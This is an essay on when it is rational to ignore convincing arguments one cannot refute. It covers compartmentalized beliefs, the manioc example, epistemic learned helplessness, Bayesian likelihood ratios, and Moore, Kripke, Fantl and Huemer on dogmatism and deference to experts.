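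### Did compartments evolve as a protection?

In the warship comment, rwallace gave advice but also made a claim about history, that human thought is compartmentalized for the same good reason warships are. A later reader doubted this, arguing that evolution has no foresight, so the parts of a mind are separate by default until something connects them. Someone else distinguished three possible histories: natural selection may have favored connected minds without getting very far, been indifferent, or favored compartments. A defender of the third suggested that parts of the brain evolved to handle particular kinds of information and might work worse if they received everything.

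If compartments evolved as a protection, they should mostly surround dangerous ideas, but if they are the default, they should turn up everywhere, including where they only do harm. The examples fit the default better, since failing a card puzzle or taking the hotel room they had meant to avoid doesn't make people safer. Scientific American's *The Mind's Compartments Create Conflicting Beliefs* cites a 2012 paper which found that scientific knowledge suppresses people's earlier intuitions but doesn't replace them. Outdated intuitions about physics don't protect anyone, so their survival suggests that people add new beliefs without removing the old ones.

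Mathematics also gives a reason to expect gaps. Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations one might have to check for a contradiction. For 300 beliefs the number is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hofstadter pointed out that nobody knows a method that is always fast for checking whether even simple logical statements are consistent. This means that nobody could have a perfectly connected mind, but many such checks are easy in practice, and the argument doesn't explain why a person fails to connect one particular pair of beliefs.

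So the evolutionary argument for trusting compartments is weak. They may still protect people by accident, just as forgetting about letters would protect someone from swindlers who write them. The objection also doesn't apply to Goetz's version, because he thought defenses came mainly from culture, and a culture could learn over centuries which commandments to ignore.

### The manioc case

The best-known evidence that a culture can hold useful knowledge its members can't explain comes from the preparation of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes it in *The Secret of Our Success*, and the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* quotes him at length. Bitter varieties of manioc release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid into a drink, and let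 the fiber and starch sit for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who decides to think for herself. She concludes that the purpose of processing the roots is to remove their bitter taste, and finds that boiling them is enough to do this. Nobody gets sick right away, but years or decades later her family develops swollen necks, nerve damage and paralysis, and she has little chance of connecting these with the food. Henrich calls the procedure causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow it can't work out what each step is for. If someone argued that the extra steps were a waste of time, she would have no answer, but she would still be right to keep doing them. Alexander presented his review of Henrich's book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, as the next in a sequence after his essay on learned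 helplessness.

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, think the mother has better reasons than Henrich allows. They note that the laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait looks pointless, and it takes time but hardly any effort. Darna Dufour, who had done most of the field research, told them that the wait ferments the dough, giving the bread a sourdough taste and a texture the Tukanoans prefer. Mercier and Morin admit that people may have come to like the taste because their bread has always had it. To test this, they suggest giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

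Other details also complicate the story of manioc (cassava). Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, report that Tukanoans grow mainly high-cyanide roots although they have low-cyanide ones, and suspected that better harvests were part of the reason. DirectedEvolution, a pseudonymous reader reviewing Benquo's *Reason isn't magic* (2019), wondered whether Amazonian peoples had evolved to clear cyanide more easily, but had no evidence for it. The physician Hans Rosling traced a 1981 outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique to people eating unprocessed roots. They had always known that the roots needed three days of processing, but the harvest had failed, they had sold their processed manioc at record prices, and they were hungry.

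Even if Mercier and Morin are right about the bread, Henrich's general point holds for some practices. A person's inability to justify a custom is poor evidence against it when many generations have tried it and those who did it badly fell ill. That gives some support to Goetz, since people have long ignored the commandment to stone adulterers, with good results. It gives much less support to ignoring a new idea, because no culture has had centuries to learn which parts of it are dangerous. A person who dismisses the idea out of habit may be avoiding something harmful or something beneficial. Cultural selection also favors customs that help a group survive, whether or not they are kind or rest on true beliefs.

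### Beliefs that are wrongly joined

In December 2016, Salamon returned to the subject with more sympathy for people who avoid the truth. In her example, a little girl who wants to be a writer shows her teacher a story in which she has spelled "ocean" as "oshun". When the teacher corrects her, she insists that she spelled it right, bursts into tears and hides in the closet, repeating that she can be a writer. Salamon pictures the child's mind as holding several questions in one bucket, including whether she spelled the word correctly and whether she is allowed to pursue her ambition. To the girl, admitting the mistake would mean giving up writing. Denying it is silly, but it protects her from the worse error of abandoning her ambition.

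Salamon used to disapprove of such flinches in herself and try to force her way past them. She now asks what would be so bad about learning the thing, then deals with each question separately. In 2008 she caught herself hurrying to buy a pizza before she could think about the cost. She promised herself that she could still have the pizza after thinking about it, if she still wanted it, and her reluctance to think disappeared. CFAR taught the idea and found that most of its alumni recognized it, but the *Bucket Errors* chapter of its handbook acknowledges that the idea "has no formal research behind it".

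A few weeks later, *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017), another LessWrong post, combined this with Goetz's argument. Reasoning produces beliefs of the form "if P, then Q". Someone who accepts such a belief and has a bad idea about P will then have a bad idea about Q, so reasoning can merge buckets that were better apart. Salamon's technique is a way to separate them again. A commenter added that the connection also works in reverse, because finding a problem with Q gives someone a reason to doubt P.

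The little girl needs a weaker connection, since one misspelled word is almost no evidence of whether she can write. Goetz's converts need weaker connections too. Suppose a man's confidence that the Bible is literally true rises from 10 to 90 percent while he is seriously ill. He thinks 20 percent of people with his illness recover anyway. If he believes that prayer would raise this to 30 percent in a world where the Bible is true, his estimate of his chance of recovery after praying rises from 21 to 29 percent, and he keeps seeing the doctor. If he takes the Bible to guarantee a cure, the same change in faith raises his estimate from 28 to 92 percent, and he may well stay home. His beliefs are fully connected in both cases. To find out which belief about prayer is closer to the truth, he would have to look at what happens to other sick people who pray.

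## When is it right to ignore an argument you cannot refute?

People can test whether prayer cures disease by counting how many patients recover, but readers of ancient history can't observe the Bronze Age, so they have little to go on except arguments. Scott Alexander came up with the idea of epistemic learned helplessness after a long series of such arguments changed his mind back and forth.

### Velikovsky and his rivals

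Scott Alexander's essay begins with a friend who wanted people to accept proven arguments. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided this was a terrible idea. He thought he could out-argue an average uneducated person on most topics, until she could say only that his points all fit together but she still knew he was wrong. Under his friend's rule, she would have to give in. Alexander also knew that other people could do the same to him.

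When Scott Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the history of the ancient Near East and also believed that Venus had once been a comet. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look up the rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been dumb enough to believe Velikovsky. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted him. This went on for several more rounds.

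He got out by reading other cranks. They traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but at most one of the four could be true, so at least three false ones had convinced him. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning the subject, so he chose to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now brings him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was completely different, he will nod, agree that it makes sense, and refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it is right.

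Alexander sees the same policy in responsible doctors. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the latest exciting studies and then, almost immediately, that 50 to 90 percent of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thought the second complaint explained the first. He finds theories that blame every illness on some obscure chemical pathway very convincing unless he is an expert in that area of medicine. The medical profession responds by trusting nothing until it has been through many studies and meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

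Doctors who ignore exciting new findings are following a milder policy than the one Scott Alexander applies to arguments about the Bronze Age, because they are waiting for a better test. Suppose 30 percent of such findings are true, and a large repeat study confirms 80 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. A finding that passes then has an 87 percent chance of being true, up from 30 percent. A doctor is therefore right to ignore the first study and act on the second.

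Alexander therefore thinks taking ideas seriously should be the last skill a person learns, after every skill that helps her tell which ideas are correct. The people he knows who are best at it are also the smartest. He suggests this is because only very smart people can take ideas seriously without immediate disaster, and everyone else has been talked into enough terrible things to stop. He thinks others explain the pattern by supposing that it takes intelligence to overcome the habit of ignoring ideas. Even the smartest people he knows don't live by certain arguments they can't answer, such as the one that we are probably living in a computer simulation.

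Intelligence may not protect people much against convincing but wrong arguments. A commenter called danarmak pointed out that smart people are good at convincing themselves, so the best arguments they hear are usually their own. Someone who has won every debate since school may never have learned how often she is wrong.

### When a convincing argument is no evidence

Alexander justifies his refusal in a single parenthetical remark that ignoring an argument is the correct Bayesian action if a false one would sound just as convincing as a true one. This justification depends heavily on the two being equally convincing.

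Suppose an argument convinces a reader with probability a if its conclusion is true and with probability b if its conclusion is false. If it convinces her, she should multiply her odds on the conclusion by the likelihood ratio, a/b.

Suppose she initially thinks a theory has a 1 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a true theory would convince her 90 percent of the time.

| Chance that a false theory convinces her (b) | a/b | Her probability if it convinces her | Her probability if it doesn't |
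|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3% | 0.14% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 48% | 0.10% |

The first row describes Alexander reading a book about Atlantis, where his reaction is worthless as evidence. In the second row, the argument triples the odds, but the theory is still very probably false. Even if false theories fool a reader only one time in a hundred, she ends up slightly short of even odds. To raise the probability from 1 percent to 50 percent, she needs a likelihood ratio of 99, so no more than about one false theory in 110 can fool her.

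The last column uses the same rule with 1 − a and 1 − b. A careful reader learns something when an argument fails to convince her, but someone who finds everything convincing doesn't.

The commenter gwern objected that Alexander's conclusion needs further assumptions. If half of your beliefs are false, but 90 percent of the arguments you hear are for true conclusions, you would do better to believe everything you hear, even if the false arguments are exactly as convincing as the true ones. Another reader, gjm11, replied that someone who hears mostly true conclusions is unlikely to end up with half their beliefs false. Gwern's general point is still right. Even when the quality of an argument is no evidence for its conclusion, the fact that a particular person is making it may be, depending on how often people like that are right. In Alexander's case, this evidence probably supports his refusal,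 since most popular books that claim to overturn ancient history are wrong.

### What makes b large

One obvious influence is the arguer's skill. Readers of the repost debated an extreme case, a superintelligent machine that could talk a human into anything. One of them compared it to an adult telling a four-year-old that a field in a photograph is a marshmallow farm, which takes almost no effort. A commenter called Dan L accepted that such a machine could convince him of false things, but not exactly as easily as true ones, because what he already knows would always make some difference. If he is right, greater skill pushes a/b toward 1 but never quite reaches it.

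People can mislead others without lying by choosing which facts to mention. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave things out. He points out, truthfully, that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines the term as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and says it can be highly misleading but still useful.

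True evidence can mislead when a seller chooses which of it to mention. Suppose a buyer thinks a box is equally likely to contain a diamond or be empty. There are ten possible marks, such as a blue stamp, and each independently appears on 60 percent of boxes with diamonds and 40 percent of empty ones. The seller truthfully mentions three. Each mark multiplies the odds of a diamond by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so three of them raise even odds to 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent. But a seller who wants the sale would have mentioned every mark he could find, so the buyer can infer that the other seven are missing. Each missing mark multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, which brings them to 1.5³ × (1/1.5)⁷, or about 0.2, and the probability of a diamond falls to 16 percent. She should therefore decline to buy, even though she should believe everything he told her.

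*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* argues that if a person expects an advocate to offer his best argument, and it turns out to be weak, she can reasonably trust his conclusion less than before. This response can be a sensible inference that the advocate had no better argument, though psychologists have treated it as irrational.

In Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line*, a clever arguer hired by the higher bidder writes down his conclusion before he has thought of any reasons for it. He would have written the same conclusion whether or not it was true, so it is evidence only of who paid him. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) replied that the arguer still has to come up with supporting reasons. For many false claims, someone with ordinary resources can't produce a convincing argument, so a convincing one is still weak evidence for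 its conclusion. That seems right for a single hired arguer and a single claim.

Bookshops differ because readers there meet only theories that have already convinced somebody. One commenter, emiliobumachar, called this survival bias, and another, baconbits9, noted that there is only one correct position for a nearly endless number of false ones. Suppose 200 people have each proposed a false theory of the Flood, and each theory has a 1 percent chance of convincing Alexander. The chance that at least one would convince him is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent, and publishers keep the convincing ones in print.

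The reader's knowledge also matters a great deal. A commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's memory of discussing Velikovsky with a distinguished professor of Semitics. The professor thought the ancient history was nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy. Sagan had "rather the opposite view". Each man had a small b for the half of the theory he knew about and a large b for the other half. If they had told each other only what impressed them, both would have come away thinking better of Velikovsky.

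Finally, a long argument can fail in more places than a short one. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps and a reader is 95 percent sure of each. If the steps are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change how likely the others are, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With twenty steps it is 36 percent. If all ten steps rest on a single chronicle, so that they are either all true or all false, the chance is 95 percent. If at most one of the ten can be false, it is 50 percent. In all three ten-step cases she will have agreed with every step, and she may feel just as convinced at the end. Celandine13, the reader who thought weird claims weren't that hard to check, used a version of this as a rule of thumb and trusted claims with five parts less than claims with one.

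The calculation also works backward. If the ten steps together prove the conclusion, the conclusion is at least as likely as all ten steps being true. A reader who gives it only a 1 percent chance can't also be 95 percent sure of each step. If she trusts all the steps equally and treats them as independent, she can be at most 63 percent sure of each, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 1 percent. Alexander calls an argument perfectly sensible and then dismisses its conclusion, which is consistent because he doubts his own feeling of certainty, his only reason for trusting the steps.

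### Should the change be exactly zero?

By his own reasoning, Alexander is entitled to refuse "even the slightest possibility" only if false arguments convince exactly as often as true ones. That premise drew some of the sharpest criticism of the repost. One commenter called it clearly wrong. He said true arguments must have some advantage, though not an overwhelming one, or nobody could ever learn anything, including the experts. He thought Alexander should raise his probability for a conclusion a little after hearing a convincing argument for it.

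When a and b are close, a convincing argument should barely change a reader's belief. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, it moves the reader from 1 percent to 1.12 percent. A commenter called AlexOfUrals defended rounding this to nothing, arguing that people have limited time and can't measure their own beliefs that finely. Someone who tries to make the adjustment may only add noise.

The philosopher Michael Huemer had made a stronger version of this defense in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He wrote that an ideal reasoner would generally expect more information to improve her beliefs, but that ordinary people tend to give their own impressions too much weight compared with those of experts. In the example above, ignoring the argument leaves the reader 0.12 percentage points too low. If she tries to adjust and overcorrects, she could easily end up at 20 percent, about 19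 points too high. Someone likely to do that makes a smaller error by ignoring the argument.

But the small amounts add up. Ten independent arguments for the same claim, each with a ratio of 0.9/0.8, would together raise her probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent, and fifty would raise it to 78 percent. If she rounds each one down to nothing, she will stay at 1 percent. Books about Atlantis borrow so much from each other that fifty of them may provide little more evidence than one, so she loses little by ignoring them all. Rounding down would do more damage in a field where people working separately keep reaching the same odd conclusion.

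Some readers thought Alexander had given up too early. One had visited Yale while choosing a college and seen two films about the campaign to abolish the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated people it suspected of disloyalty. The first argued convincingly that the campaign was a communist plot, and the second that the first film was a fraud. He decided to hear both sides before forming an opinion, and not to hold it too confidently. Enkidum replied that there are thousands of such disputes and that the best of us might learn to judge a couple of dozen in a lifetime. PeterDonis added that most of them don't matter to the people who hear about them. For example, Alexander's daily life would be the same even if Venus really was a comet.

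### Which fields, and whose word?

Alexander ignores arguments he cannot refute only in unfamiliar fields that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He first has to judge whether a field fits that description, and he could get that wrong too.

In the 2013 version he is unsure. He had come across *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking standard diet advice, and it terrified him because it made a strong case that the medical establishment could be very wrong. He couldn't tell whether it was another Velikovsky. If it wasn't, he didn't know how much of the establishment's views to reject, and wondered whether he would have to read the papers on homeopathy with an open mind. He cut this passage before reposting the essay in June 2019, and the later version seems more settled as a result.

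A commenter called siodine suggested checking arguments against reality, as programmers test each part of a program. Alexander answered that this was exactly the problem, because people can usually choose which of several conflicting studies to believe. He agreed that questions anyone can easily test attract the fewest cranks. Fields can therefore be roughly sorted by how often people in them find out whether they were right. A plumber finds out regularly, so she has some idea of her own a and b, while an amateur historian may never find out.

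A field can also mislead outsiders because nobody has answered its cranks. Alexander made this point to Chris Hallquist, who had found that the creationism debate eventually became clear. Alexander thought creationism was a special case because he had been nearly certain of evolution to begin with and experts had answered creationists point by point. He thought he couldn't have answered some of the better arguments himself without a daunting amount of research. Historians rarely reply to pseudohistorians, and he had never found a mainstream nutritionist who really addressed the advocates of paleo diets. He complained that skeptics often attacked positions their opponents didn't hold. For example, they would tell homeopaths that their remedies contain no atoms of the active ingredient, though homeopaths already know this and their theory depends on it.

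He also chose to believe the professors, which is a separate decision from ignoring the cranks. Huemer's paper makes a fuller case for believing experts. He compares three ways of forming an opinion on a public controversy: adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgment, and weighing the arguments for oneself. Nobody would choose an instrument that is right 60 percent of the time over one that is right 80 percent of the time, even if the worse one were her own eyes. When the experts agree, he argues, a person who thinks the question through can only agree with them and gain nothing, disagree and probably be wrong, or end up undecided and miss a belief that was probably true. When they disagree, the question is too hard for them and presumably for her, so she should suspend judgment.

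Huemer saw that most experts on reasoning recommend thinking for oneself, so anyone who followed his advice to defer to experts would have to reject it. He replied that he was addressing the experts, who could accept his argument on its merits and then pass it on to everyone else. He also made exceptions for private decisions, which no expert has studied, and for subjects whose experts are more biased than ordinary people. But people have to notice that bias for themselves. Another philosopher has argued that sensible trust in authorities already involves critical thinking, which seems hard to deny.

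A law student who commented on the repost gave an example in which deferring to eminent people would have been a bad mistake. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a law allowing the state to sterilize people by force. The student had researched the history and found that virtually everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons, and the student considered him wrong about everything else. Other commenters attributed his dissent to his Catholicism. If Butler simply refused to be moved by clever arguments, he was right to do so, but a judge who refused and then deferred to eminent people would have voted with the majority.

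Ignoring arguments they cannot refute also keeps people in whatever beliefs they started with. Alexander acknowledges that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. In the comments, PeterDonis wrote that people who believe the Earth is 6,000 years old also practice learned helplessness when they dismiss the evidence for evolution because they are sure it has a flaw somewhere. Bugmaster noted that nothing restricts the strategy to people whose beliefs are already correct. Alexander took his prior from archaeology departments, which he had good reason to think more reliable than himself. A creationist will feel the same about his pastor, and has to ask how often the pastor is right on questions the creationist can check himself.

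### The case for never changing your mind

In July 2023 a LessWrong user posted a mock-serious essay arguing that people should never update their beliefs. It starts from Julia Galef's book on clear thinking, *The Scout Mindset*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review The Scout Mindset*, Galef contrasts soldiers, who treat an inquiry as a battle for their own side, with scouts, the model she prefers. The user pointed out that scouting is one of the most dangerous jobs in an army, and that unexplored intellectual territory is full of wrong arguments.

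The user's reasons are mostly sound. The user cites Huemer on the futility of thinking for oneself, and adds that writers and recommendation algorithms select arguments for their power to persuade. Many of the opinions a person hears come from the same few sources, and repetition alone makes them more convincing. Changing one's mind also takes effort and makes it harder for other people to rely on one. The user therefore advises readers to disagree with ideas even when they have no arguments, and to hold weak opinions that they rarely change. In a disclaimer at the end, however, the user says that people should sometimes change their minds. Some commenters found the joke profound, and the user later wrote that it was very funny but took no real stance on when to defer to experts.

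The joke conclusion fails because all of these reasons apply just as well to the arguments that support what a person already believes. Suppose she starts at 50 percent and hears ten arguments on each side, each of which multiplies the odds for its side by 1.2. She stays at 50 percent whether she counts them all or ignores them all. But if she dismisses the ten she dislikes as propaganda and counts the rest, her odds become 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2 to 1, and she will be 86 percent sure even though the evidence is evenly balanced. Yudkowsky had already added a note to *The Bottom Line* that he meant it as a caution for one's own thinking, since calling an opponent a clever arguer is itself a clever argument.

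## What have philosophers said about unanswered arguments?

Scott Alexander ignores arguments about the Bronze Age because he doesn't trust himself to judge them. Philosophers have mostly discussed rejecting an argument for a different reason, that its conclusion is obviously false. Their standard example comes from Zeno of Elea, who argued about 2,500 years ago that nothing moves. A runner has to reach the halfway point of a track, then the halfway point of what remains, and so on forever, so he never reaches the end. Hardly anyone who hears this stops believing in motion, even if they can't say what is wrong with the argument.

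### Moore's reply

G. E. Moore gave a short proof that there is a world outside our minds: here is one hand, and here is another. Thomas Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, thinks the proof has distracted readers from a deeper idea in Moore's work about how to defend a belief against an argument. If a person is surer that a conclusion is false than that all the premises are true, she can reject the argument without knowing which premise is wrong. David Lewis used the term "Moorean fact" for anything we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Michael Huemer gives a similar rule in his newsletter post *We Can Know*, where he says an argument should persuade someone only if its premises, taken together, seemed more plausible to her at the start than the denial of its conclusion.

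Suppose a woman is 99 percent sure that things move. A skeptic offers her five premises, each of which seems 95 percent likely to her, and then shows that together they imply that nothing moves. If the premises are independent of each other and of her belief in motion, the chance that all five are true was 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. She has now learned that motion and the five premises can't all be true, so she has to rule out that combination. Three others remain:

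- Things move and at least one premise is false (22.4 percent).
- Nothing moves and all the premises are true (0.8 percent).
- Nothing moves and at least one premise is false (0.2 percent).

These give motion a probability of 96 percent when scaled up to total 100 percent. The table compares this with the effect of an equally good argument against something she was only 70 percent sure of, such as where her great-grandfather was born.

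| | Belief she held at 99% | Belief she held at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief afterward | 96% | 35% |
| Each premise afterward (95% before) | 79% | 89% |
| All five premises afterward (77% before) | 3% | 51% |

In the first case, she barely changes her mind about motion but trusts every premise less, and she still doesn't know which one is false. In the second, she should give up her belief. Moore's reply therefore works only for things a person has good reason to be very sure of, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether her 99 percent confidence is justified.

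Kelly says that when someone searches an argument and finds no flaw, either it has none or she isn't clever or well informed enough to see it. If the argument concludes that nothing moves, he thinks the second explanation will always be better. If this is dogmatism, he says, it is an unusually modest kind, because she keeps her belief that things move by doubting her own abilities. The skeptic distrusts appearances everywhere else, but wants her to trust that the argument is flawless because it appears to be.

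Kelly also considers why someone might reject all such arguments in advance instead of judging each on its merits. They may know that skeptics are ingenious and that they will be tempted to give in when they can't answer an argument. A policy of rejecting them all protects against that, much as Alexander's policy protects him from books about Atlantis. Kelly thinks Mooreans usually mean something stronger, that under the correct rules for changing one's beliefs, it is never reasonable to abandon a Moorean fact because of a philosophical argument. He sympathizes with Mooreans, but he criticizes several versions of their view and admits that the view is hard to distinguish from dogmatism.

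On the usual version, experience or a scientific discovery could still overturn a Moorean fact. William Lycan, who also defends Moore, holds that science can correct common sense but that metaphysics and philosophical intuition "can only throw spitballs", according to the review of his book *On Evidence in Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Susanna Rinard argues against this distinction in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, on the grounds that scientific arguments also depend on philosophical assumptions. For example, astronomers who denied the once obvious belief that the Earth stands still had to assume something about what makes one theory better than another. If their arguments were good enough to overturn common sense, those assumptions must have been more credible than the belief they overturned. A purely philosophical argument could then have premises just as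 credible. This seems right, but Zeno's argument would succeed only if its premises were that credible.

Skeptics also complain that Mooreans win by decree. Lycan discusses a passage in which a skeptic asks why common sense should be presumed true until proven false when the skeptical hypothesis isn't. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, connects the dispute with what Roderick Chisholm called the problem of the criterion. People need a test to sort real knowledge from mere opinion, but they need examples of real knowledge to check the test. Pickavance argues that there are only two solutions, one of which is a form of skepticism, and that Kelly's critique of the skeptic fails.

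### The dogmatism paradox

Kelly compares the policy of rejecting arguments in advance to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke presented in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. According to Rodrigo Borges, Gilbert Harman discussed a version of it in 1973, but Kripke published his own only in 2011. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person knows that some claim is true.
2. She therefore knows that any evidence against it is evidence against something true, and so is misleading.
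3. She should disregard evidence that she knows is misleading.
4. She should therefore disregard any evidence against the claim that she meets in the future.

This would allow anyone who knows something to ignore further arguments about it. Few philosophers accept that conclusion, but it isn't obvious which step to reject. The paradox is therefore itself an unanswered argument of the kind Moore's reply is meant to address.

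Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose a man parked outside the library this morning and knows that his car is there. A colleague then tells him that she saw a truck towing a car like his from that street. If he was 99 percent sure before, and her report is 50 times as likely if his car is gone, the odds that it is still there fall from 99:1 to 99:50, a probability of about 66 percent. He no longer knows where his car is, so he no longer knows that her report is misleading. His earlier knowledge doesn't entitle him to ignore her report, even if the truck took someone else's car.

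Kripke's own version mainly concerned a decision people make before any new evidence arrives. Someone who knows a claim is true could resolve never to read anything against it, and then no new evidence would destroy her knowledge. Harman's answer doesn't rule out this plan, because it applies only after she has seen new evidence. The best objection is probably that people who are wrong but think they know would make the same resolution for the same reasons and never find out, and feeling sure doesn't show that she isn't one of them.

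### Fantl's defense of the closed mind

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2018) accepts the dogmatist's conclusion for some cases, arguing that people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded about arguments against what they know. He counts someone as open-minded toward an argument if they are willing to become less confident when they have spent some time with it, find every step compelling and can't expose a flaw. For example, someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy shouldn't be open-minded toward arguments that Oswald was following orders. Fantl also intends his view to cover disputed claims about vaccines, global warming and the existence of God.

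Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives the argument in three steps:

- **Knowledge can survive.** A person can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though she can't find any hole in an argument against it.
- **Knowledge justifies action.** If she knows something, she should do whatever it gives her a decisive reason to do. If she knows that a glass contains petrol, she shouldn't drink it.
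- **Misleading arguments deserve no weight.** The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident of its conclusion.

Harman could accept most of this, since he said only that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and Fantl says only that it sometimes doesn't. The dispute is therefore about when knowledge survives, and Fantl gives little help with that. He admits that his advice is complete only for someone who can work out whether she knows the argument is misleading, and he leaves the question of how to work that out to the rest of epistemology. His conclusion is more useful as a reply to critics, who can't grant that she knows the argument is misleading and also complain that she is closed-minded about it.

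Fantl also claims that amateurs can sometimes be more immune to misleading arguments than experts. The wedding pitch shows how this could happen. The nurse couldn't find a flaw in the stranger's scheme but remained about 97 percent sure that it was a fraud. The auditor started out just as sure, but her confidence fell to 62 percent when she found no flaw, because she would normally have found one in a fraud. If the scheme was a fraud, the auditor's skill made her easier to mislead than the nurse.

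In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne (2024) questions whether an amateur's knowledge survives unanswered arguments more easily. One difficulty is that an amateur who can't judge the arguments against a claim usually can't judge those for it either. The nurse was confident because strangers' schemes often fail, which she could know without understanding finance. An amateur who believes something only because an earlier book convinced him has no such support, so he probably didn't know it in the first place.

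Ballantyne also suggests that a person might be open-minded if she is willing to keep thinking about an argument but hasn't decided whether she would change her mind. Fantl compares her to a man who, when asked whether he would rob a bank if he found the vault open and the guard unarmed, says it would depend on the details. Fantl would call that man willing to rob a bank. The analogy is a little unfair, since most people already know they shouldn't rob banks, while a person who keeps thinking may not yet know whether the argument is any good.

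Miriam Schleifer McCormick raises a social objection in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024). She argues that because harmful false beliefs spread, people have good reason to engage with at least some of those who hold them. She suggests treating such beliefs somewhat as one treats a friend's troubling emotions. Fantl agrees that this can work but finds it very hard to do. In McCormick's example, a lonely friend has turned to the QAnon conspiracy theory, and Fantl thinks such a friend would want to discuss it point by point. He thinks that blaming the friend's beliefs on months stuck at home would insult him, while going through his websites and pretending he might convince you would deceive him about something that matters to him. Fantl thinks some people have the charm to avoid both, but says he has never managed it.

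### Huemer's advice to defer

Moore and Fantl both start from something a person knows, while Huemer starts from how reliable she is compared with other people. He advises accepting the experts' consensus, or suspending judgment where there is none. This is close to modest epistemology, the policy of deferring to experts or to the average opinion instead of one's own reasoning. Huemer points out in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that nobody tells a friend with chronic stomach pain to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself.

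Huemer argues that a person who compromises by consulting the experts and also weighing the evidence herself should give her own impression very little weight. On his figures, an expert is right 80 percent of the time and she is right 60 percent of the time. If all their judgments are independent, each expert's opinion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while hers multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If nine experts split five to four on a question that started at even odds, the odds favor the majority by 4 to 1. If she sides with the minority, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1, and she should still believe the majority.

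Huemer also gives a puzzle for teachers of critical thinking. A sincere student who has passed the course tells her professor that she has studied the nature of morality thoroughly and concluded that moral statements don't express beliefs. The professor wouldn't adopt this view on her word. Huemer asks why her method should convince her if it isn't reliable enough to convince the professor. A partial answer is that she and the professor could both move a little toward her conclusion, but then she should hold it about as weakly as he does, and few textbooks give that advice.

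Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies that reasonable deference already requires critical thinking, because a person has to decide who the experts are, whether they agree, and whether bias has corrupted them. Huemer defines critical thinking more narrowly, as judging arguments without giving weight to who makes them, so he and Ritola disagree partly about what the term means. Ritola's point still matters in practice, because picking the wrong experts can do as much damage as misjudging an argument.

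In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya objects that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability. Vaidya also values it because people form what he calls a critical identity by practicing it, including on public questions such as health care and gun control. That may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but it doesn't make the student's conclusion about morality more likely to be true.

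### Novices and experts

Both novices and experts can use Moore's reply, since a child can be as sure as a physicist that things move. Fantl also allows both to refuse, provided they really have the knowledge. Huemer excuses only novices, because if experts didn't judge arguments on their merits, there would be no informed opinion for anyone else to adopt.

Suppose an archaeologist reads Velikovsky and can't find his mistake in an evening. Moore's reply would allow her to reject Velikovsky's conclusion if she is more confident in her radiocarbon dates than in his premises. Fantl would say she can stay unmoved if she still knows that the standard chronology is right, although her failure to find the mistake should worry her more than it would worry Alexander. Huemer would expect her to keep looking for the mistake.

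Alexander's refusal fits Huemer's advice best, because he accepted the archaeologists' consensus in a field he hadn't studied. But if the archaeologists were evenly divided, Huemer would tell him to suspend judgment, while under epistemic learned helplessness he could keep whatever he already believed.

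## Should a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide what we do?

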